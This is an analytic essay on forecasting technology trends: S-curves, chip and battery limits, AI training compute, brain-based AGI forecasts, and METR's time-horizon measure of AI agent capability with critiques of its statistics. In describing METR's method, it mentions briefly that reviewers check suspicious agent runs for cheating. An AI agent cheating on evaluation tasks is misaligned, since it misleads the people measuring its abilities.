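A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves. If a new technology arrives every five years, each with ten times the ceiling of the one before, their total grows tenfold every five years, or doubles every 18 months. Growth is somewhat uneven as each technology takes over from the last. For the trend to continue, the ceilings must keep rising by the same factor, and each new technology must at first grow faster than the overall trend because it starts far behind. If one arrives five years late, growth nearly stops until it arrives.

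Computing fits this description over a long period. The futurist Ray Kurzweil charted the speed of calculating machines from 1900 to 2000 across five families of technology, the latest being integrated circuits. Speed rose by a factor of about 100 trillion, doubling about every two years.

Dividing a past trend into S-curves is easy, but it doesn't explain why each successor came along in time. Incentives partly explain it, since a replacement becomes more valuable as the old technology runs out of room to improve, and a growing market can pay for a more expensive one. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising, for example, chipmakers put several cores on a chip. But incentives don't guarantee a successor, and battery makers needed a safe lithium-metal electrode for decades without getting one.

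### A design that works better when smaller

Sivaram's main argument is that chips had a physical advantage that solar panels and batteries lack. Engineers could improve transistors repeatedly by shrinking them, but a smaller solar panel catches less sunlight. Panels became cheaper through larger factories, automation, cheaper materials and less waste, while their design changed little.

Computer chips have improved far more than solar panels. Sivaram compares a 1963 IBM computer that performed about 7,000 calculations a second with a 2013 graphics chip that performed about 4 trillion, a 570-million-fold gain, or over a billionfold after adjusting for size. Over the same half-century, a commercial silicon panel of a given area roughly doubled its output, to about 15% of the energy in the sunlight. Sivaram admits that the comparison is unequal, because no panel can convert more than 100%.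 Starting from 15%, efficiency can double fewer than three times before reaching that limit.

Flamm points out that in 1965 Moore expected to reach 65,000 components by using a larger area of silicon, with feature sizes engineers could already print. Sivaram therefore overstates the role of shrinking transistors when he says that Moore based the forecast on their physics. Shrinking became central later, and its physics still explains why chips improved so much faster than batteries in performance.

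Shrinking explains falling costs less well than it explains gains in performance. Sivaram expected cheaper panels to matter little, because panels made up less than a quarter of the cost of a rooftop installation. Yet the overall cost of solar power fell 15% a year in the 2010s, even though solar power had no design that could be shrunk. Repeated shrinking seems to be necessary for a billionfold improvement in performance, but an industry can make a product several times cheaper without it.

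### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

All of these causes can run out, and there is little sign of this in the data beforehand. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two S-curves that start at almost the same value and growth rate, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 100,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
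| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 14,078 |

Suppose a forecaster in year 6 has seven yearly readings from the curve with the lower ceiling. The best-fitting exponential is within 2% of every reading, and its doubling time is only five days too long. Extended to year 14, it predicts about 14,600, but the true value is 942. If the readings had come from the curve with the higher ceiling, almost the same exponential would have been nearly right.

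Fitting an S-curve instead doesn't solve the problem, because a small error in the latest reading can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose growth is truly exponential, with no ceiling, and the forecaster knows the early growth exactly but measures year 6 as 57.6 instead of 64, which is 10% too low. The S-curve through that point has a ceiling of 576, so growth would appear to stop at ten times the current reading. If the reading is 10% too high, no S-curve fits, and growth appears to have no limit. Real measurements of technology are rarely accurate to 10%.

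### The dispute over S-curves

A common reply to exponential forecasts is that all exponentials eventually turn into S-curves. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees that this is technically true but objects that people use it to argue that a trend will end before it reaches some worrying level, even though it gives no date for the end.

Alexander's evidence is a set of forecasts that showed trends levelling off too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates in countries where they were falling would decline more slowly, but they kept falling at about the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off at last, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed the amount of solar power the world installs levelling off soon after publication, but it kept growing.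 The third example is Ge and colleagues' sigmoid for AI time horizons.

These cases show that experts can make the same mistake year after year, because each new forecast starts from the latest figure and predicts that the trend will bend from there. They do not show that this mistake is more common than expecting a trend to continue when it is about to bend, since Alexander chose them as conspicuous failures. Someone arguing the other side could list equally conspicuous failures, including forecasts that chip components would keep doubling every year and that clock speeds would keep rising as they did in the 1990s.

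Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come closest to a fair count of how often trends continue. They were slightly too optimistic beyond about a decade, which gives some support to people who expect trends to bend over long periods. For technologies that were improving, the results support Alexander on shorter forecasts. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a slowdown either to explain what will cause it or to assume that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who predicts that a trend will continue for much longer than that.

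### What can date a slowdown

A calculated physical limit gives the latest date at which a trend can bend. If a quantity doubles every D years, the time it has left is

time left = D · log2(limit / current level)

The best iron-phosphate battery cells store 230 Wh/kg, and the theoretical maximum is about 370. If they improved at 4.3% a year, the pace of lithium-ion cells from 1991 to 2018, they would reach the maximum in about 11 years, so their improvement has to slow before then. An error in the estimated limit matters less when growth is fast. A tenfold error changes the date at which the trend would reach the limit by 3.3 doublings, which is under seven years for something that doubles every two years, but more than half a century for something that doubles every 16.

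The limit has to apply to the quantity itself, though, not just to one way of improving it. IEEE's *IRDS Perspectives* (2023), from the body that took over the chip roadmaps, has a chart captioned "The end is near" about the thinning insulator in transistors, the barrier that a new material removed.

Another way to estimate when a trend might bend is to calculate when its inputs would exhaust their supply. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing grew from 0.09% of American GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. At that pace it would take up the entire economy by about 2070. The industry's share has to stop growing long before then, and after that its research budget can grow no faster than the economy unless companies spend a larger part of their income on research.

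Flamm also used the causes of a trend to predict a nearer slowdown. In the late 1990s, the quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and Intel processors were falling more than 60% a year. Flamm calculated that technology, with a new node every two years and the usual design improvements, would cut the cost of a component by 41% a year, and by only 50% even under very generous assumptions. The rest of the decline had to come from temporary causes, such as intense competition and swings in demand, so Flamm concluded that the price falls would moderate, and they did. A forecaster with only the price series would have had no reason to expect this.

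The last kind of evidence that a trend will bend is the lack of a successor technology. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have calculated roughly where the last of these engines would reach its limit, and an economist could have seen that no government had a reason to pay for the next one, even though faster aircraft were probably possible. Both judgements were necessary because a successor has to work and somebody has to want to buy it. Lithium-metal batteries, for example, had plenty of willing buyers but kept catching fire.

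## Chip progress as an input to AI forecasts

Forecasters who treat chips as a cause of AI progress include a forecast of chip prices in their forecast of AI. But several steps lie between chip prices and AI progress, and a steady doubling at one step does not necessarily produce a steady doubling at the next.

### From money to a trained model

To train a language model, a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model until it predicts text well. The number of operations this takes is

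C = S · p · t · u

where S is the purchase price of the chips, p is their price-performance (peak operations per second per dollar), t is the running time in seconds and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay from 2023, puts utilisation at 30–75%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

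According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 88 billion 16-bit operations per second. A billion dollars' worth of chips, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, would therefore perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Better algorithms produce the same result with less computation. If a new method needs a third as many operations, each one is equivalent to three under the old method. According to Epoch AI, researchers often multiply training computation by this efficiency gain and call the product effective compute.

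Scaling laws relate computation to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to Constantin, OpenAI found in 2020 that loss follows a power law, falling about 11% with each tenfold increase in computation.

### Why doubling the computation does not double ability

Written as a formula, the power law is

L = L0 · (C/C0)^(−a)

where L0 is the loss at a starting level of computation C0. If a tenfold increase multiplies loss by 0.89, then a is about 0.0506, and each doubling reduces loss by only 3.4%. The table starts from an invented loss of 3 and lets computation double every 5.2 months, the pace of leading language models since 2020.

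| Doublings | Computation | Years taken | Loss | Fall over the last ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.11 | 0.89 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 8.7 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 13.0 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 17.3 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Computation grows by the same factor in every row, but the loss falls by less each time. Halving the loss takes nearly 900,000 times as much computation. The real curve must also level off above zero, since no model can predict text perfectly.

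Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Constantin cites outside estimates that GPT-4 took 60–150 times as much computation as GPT-3. Under the power law, that increase lowers loss by only 19–22%. Yet GPT-3 could do little more than write sensible passages on a given topic, while GPT-4 could pass a bar exam. Ability may therefore grow much more slowly or much faster than computation, depending on how one measures it, and a scaling law alone can't be used to determine which.

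### Comparing computers with the brain

Early forecasters skipped these steps. They estimated how fast the brain computes and worked out when a computer would match it.

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put its speed at 10^14 instructions per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. A year later, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020, and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Both assumed that computing per dollar would keep growing exponentially, and Kurzweil also expected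 the doubling time to shrink.

The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ 200-fold, but that is fewer than eight doublings, or only about 11 years of progress if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months.

At Epoch AI's prices, $1,000 bought AI chips capable of about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at the end of 2025. This is very close to Moravec's figure but less than 1/200 of Kurzweil's, so Moravec's hardware forecast was about right and Kurzweil's was too fast. The comparison is loose because an operation on an AI chip is not equivalent to an event in a synapse, but a 200-fold gap is too large for differences in definition to explain.

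A computer as fast as a brain is still useless without the right program, though, and neither calculation put a price on finding one.

### The biological anchors report

Modern developers find the program by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model for a second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The core of the estimate is

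training computation = F · H · K · P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K and α come from scaling laws and convert P into the number of learning episodes needed. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds the model must act before it learns whether it did well.

Cotra assumed that the model would perform about 10^16 operations per second (F), ten times the report's central estimate for the human brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (P), slightly below the brain's number of synapses. The horizon, the amount of experience needed per training sample, was the biggest uncertainty, because anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. The resulting median estimates of training computation ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations. At 10^16 operations per second,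 even the lowest implies 10^15 seconds of training experience, or about 30 million years.

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses used short, medium and long horizons. The others used the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the genome and the computation done by evolution. Cotra weighted all six by plausibility and then asked when somebody could afford the resulting amount of computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. The largest training run was assumed to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of GDP.

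### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain does can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. He argued that how much computation a task needs depends on the method, and that evolution and engineers build things differently. He noted that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive in the year computers first drew 20 watts.

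Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late because, if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find one before then.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too slow, but not for the reason he gave. Deep learning, the method Cotra had assumed, improved faster than her report expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping the report's stranger anchors and keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

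### The parameter that failed

Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten gives a later figure of 200%, taken from a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The requirement halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something they have never built. But even 68% was far too low, because AlexNet's performance had become easy to match and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for them. Cotra had said that the estimate was the least researched of the forecasting model's main inputs.

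Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold, and says the total increase needed is about twelve orders of magnitude. A trillion-fold increase takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra also made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs.

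The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model rested on Moore's law continuing, and added briefly that the algorithmic forecast was thin. The second criticism turned out to be the better one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also made a good criticism, that Cotra had used single values for key growth rates. Ranges would have shown how much the predicted date depended on each rate. Cotra's model gave a less than 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect.

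The rate of algorithmic progress is still hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months, which is a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. Its figure includes improvements made after pretraining and tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers who are catching up can copy methods and train on the leaders' output, so this rate may well be faster than progress at the frontier.

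At the more cautious rate of threefold a year, five years of better algorithms made Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 2020 terms, or about one-eightieth of Cotra's lowest brain-based median. If this total kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that median in under two years and the highest median, 10^38, in about nine.

### Better chips or more chips

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
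|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing power available from AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training computation, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

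These figures all come from Epoch AI, but they are not interchangeable. The total for available computing power includes the buying rush of 2023, when the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold. The later 2.5-fold pace may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The price-performance trend has a 90% confidence interval of 36–66% a year, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%.

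Because these growth factors multiply, a fair way to work out each one's share of the growth is to compare their logarithms. Epoch AI did this for leading training runs since 2018. Each year, the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and they ran them 1.53 times as long. Faster chips therefore account for a little over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about 40%, and longer runs for the remaining third. Using price-performance instead gives chips almost the same share, since 49% annual growth is a quarter of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale.

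Better chips matter more for the industry as a whole. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold, and better chips account for 44% of the growth in computing power. The spending figure is plausible because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year.

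Even the chips' contribution owes less to Moore's law than it seems to. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar, or about 49% a year over nine years. If cost per transistor has been flat or rising since about 2012, cheaper transistors cannot explain this gain. Much of it must come from designs that get more AI calculation out of each transistor.

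Profit margins also affect price-performance. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high margin. Stronger competition could therefore raise price-performance by lowering margins, without any advance in engineering.

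### If transistor scaling stopped

If performance per dollar stopped improving now but training budgets kept growing 3.5-fold a year, training computation would keep growing, but significantly more slowly. It would double every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2, and after three years it would have grown 43-fold instead of 125-fold.

Chip progress would matter far more once budgets stopped growing so quickly. If spending rose by only 3% a year, training computation would still double every 1.6 years with chips improving at their current pace, but would take 23 years to double without better chips.

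Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, but developing them may also require computation. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of computation to develop and validate. If so, a hardware stall would slow algorithmic progress too.

Performance per dollar could keep improving after transistors stop shrinking. Constantin expected shrinking to reach physical limits by about 2030, but estimated that stacking components in layers could raise density at least tenfold by then, and that specialised designs might increase speed by up to another factor of ten. Gains from specialisation are limited because designers can remove unneeded circuitry only once.

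Constantin's most pessimistic scenario concerned memory. Over 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster, while the rate at which memory could supply them with data had risen only 30-fold. If those trends continued, training computation could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. Constantin also listed possible ways around the limit, including stacked memory with wider connections and algorithms that fetch data less often. Training computation kept growing about fivefold a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

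### Limits on time, money and electricity

Developers cannot keep lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it economically, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. A long run ties a developer to ageing chips and methods, so starting later with better ones can produce a better model sooner. If training time stopped growing, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

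Money is a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025, while the world total tripled each year. The two companies could outpace the industry because they held a small share of its computing power, probably 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and both growth rates continued, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

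Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It calculates that even with better chips, this spending would have to more than double every year to keep computing growing fourfold a year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would exceed the size of today's world economy by 2034. Financing is already tight. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

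Growth in computing will therefore slow unless AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Progress could still continue, because a constant budget adds chips every year, those chips keep improving, and researchers can train new models with the computation they already have.

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. If that growth continued until the end of 2030, OpenAI's capacity would reach about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. Better chips ease the limit that electricity supply places on computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third a year over the same period, so the company could keep expanding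 its computing power at roughly that pace by replacing older chips, even with a fixed supply of electricity.

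## Measuring a doubling time for AI capability

Chips and electricity come in countable units, but AI capability has no natural unit. The percentage of test questions a system gets right can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100. METR avoided this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a person takes to do it. An AI system that can do longer tasks gets a higher score, and the score has no ceiling.

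### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the measure, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR sets aside the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth fails, the task counts as 60 minutes long, which is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had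 no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

METR then turns an AI model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The third step is to fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2 t

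Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side, the logarithm of the odds, is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

If the best fit for a hypothetical agent has α = 3 and β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the agent's odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

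| Human time | Log odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 8 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 512 minutes | −2.4 | 8% |

This agent's time horizon is 2^(3/0.6) = 2^5, or 32 minutes.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each agent's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Suppose four agents, released at six-month intervals, have horizons of 8, 32, 64 and 128 minutes. The base-2 logarithms are 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.217 a month. The doubling time is 1/0.217, or 4.6 months.

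The doubling time depends on which agents are included and on their individual horizons. Without the first agent, it would be six months. If the last agent's horizon were 256 minutes instead of 128, the doubling time would be 3.75 months. But an error that multiplied every horizon by the same number would not affect the doubling time, because it would shift the whole line without changing its slope.

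The horizons are calculated without using release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method does not force the points onto a straight line, so the exponential growth is a real finding about these tasks.

### What a time horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks. An agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower, because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

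METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, is harder to measure than it seems. METR's Thomas Kwa explained in a note on the method's limitations (METR (2026)) that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose a new version of the invented agent solves 23% of the 512-minute tasks instead of 8%, and does as well as before on all the others. With equal numbers of runs at each length, refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon from 32 to 41 minutes but lowers the 80% horizon from 6.5 to 5.4 minutes, even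 though the agent has improved. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

METR chose the logistic curve because it is convenient, and other curves are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time:

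p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. With h at 32 minutes, an agent would solve 6% of 128-minute tasks, compared with 23% under the logistic curve above. On the puzzles, the two curves ranked models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The study warns that any such horizon depends on the choice of tasks and people, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

METR's results in other fields support this warning. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For tasks that involved understanding video, the time a human took hardly predicted whether an agent would succeed, so a time horizon means little there.

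### From seven months to 3.6

METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time. The first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure.

| Published | Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Released 2019–2025 | About 7 months | – | 3.3-fold |
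| January 2026 | 228 | Released since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5–5.3 months | 7-fold |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks added | Newer models included | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 months | 10-fold |

The first two rows cover different periods. The doubling time for the whole record since 2019 was still 196 days, or about six and a half months, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

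Part of the change came from the new tasks rather than from AI progress. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, about a quarter longer than on the new ones. The new set lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models, released about two years apart, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones, a difference of nearly one and a half doublings.

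The software that runs the tests also affects the measured time horizon slightly. When METR ran the same models on the old tasks with different software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within METR's error margins.

The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That interval covers a wide range of growth rates. Horizons grow 5.5-fold a year if the doubling time is 4.9 months and 52-fold if it is 2.1 months. Over two years, they grow 30-fold and 2,800-fold. The interval also overlaps a good deal with January's, so the drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. There is much stronger evidence that the doubling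 time since 2023 has been shorter than the original seven months.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original plot, but four months is roughly the later estimate for models since 2023. The same report describes tasks in the November update that test judgement, where progress is harder to score. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

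A doubling time also assumes that growth is exponential. In its 2025 paper, METR compared a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which keeps speeding up until it reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. However, Moss found four growth curves that fitted the January 2026 data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### When models outgrow the tasks

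To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of the data, and METR can only extrapolate.

Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and an agent solves 16 of the 20 tasks of that length. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, this 80% success rate gives a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the agent solves one more task, its success rate rises to 85% and its horizon to 59 hours. If it still solves 16 but the curve is slightly flatter, with β at 0.5, the horizon is 55 hours. Differences this small can raise the estimate by as much as half here, though they would hardly matter in the middle of the range.

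In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. By Cotra's count, the dataset had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

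The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In a March note, for example, METR's Alexander Barry described a mistake METR had made with regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely (METR (2026)). Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, so the trend changed too. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

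METR could solve the problem by using longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. METR had already cut back on timing in January, when it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. These estimates matter more as models improve, because the horizons of the best models depend most on the longest tasks.

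### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On a logarithmic scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian show that for METR's tasks it isn't. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log2 t)

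The flexible curve can rise steeply where longer tasks are much harder for AI and flatten where they are not. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so a model needs only a small improvement to extend its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar chances of success at any given task length, although their horizons are nearly two doublings apart.

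To check that the flexible curve wasn't merely fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted results for the fifth. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line gave almost the same answers.

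The finding affects METR's trend less than it might seem to. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability score, α, against release dates without converting it to minutes, the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's straight-line formula uses an agent's results on every task, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. METR's chart may therefore be better at tracking general ability on these tasks than at finding the exact task length that a model completes half the time.

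The flat stretch is a bigger concern for forecasting. Nobody knows whether difficulty for AI increases with task length at the same rate for tasks that take people days or weeks as for those that take minutes or hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above a day, horizons will rise quickly with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will seem to stall. Either would look like a break in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the benchmark beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. METR published its longer tasks a month later, and checking them for flat or steep stretches would be a good test of the 3.6-month figure.

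### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly, even when only one or two people finished. In late November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and doubling times with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain:

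- The confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider.
- If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. METR's average leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong, so it probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

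If every horizon is 2.3 times too low, the trend line is too low by log2 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon would be about four months too late. Failed attempts don't raise all horizons equally, but the difference between a 28% and a 47% increase is only a fifth of a doubling, which is small compared with the growth since 2019.

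An error can change the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they would be for a typical professional. Suppose a typical professional needs 10 minutes for a task recorded as 10 minutes, but 20 hours for one recorded as 10 hours. A model that advances from the first task to the second appears to have gained 5.9 doublings but has actually gained 6.9, so the true doubling time is about a seventh shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

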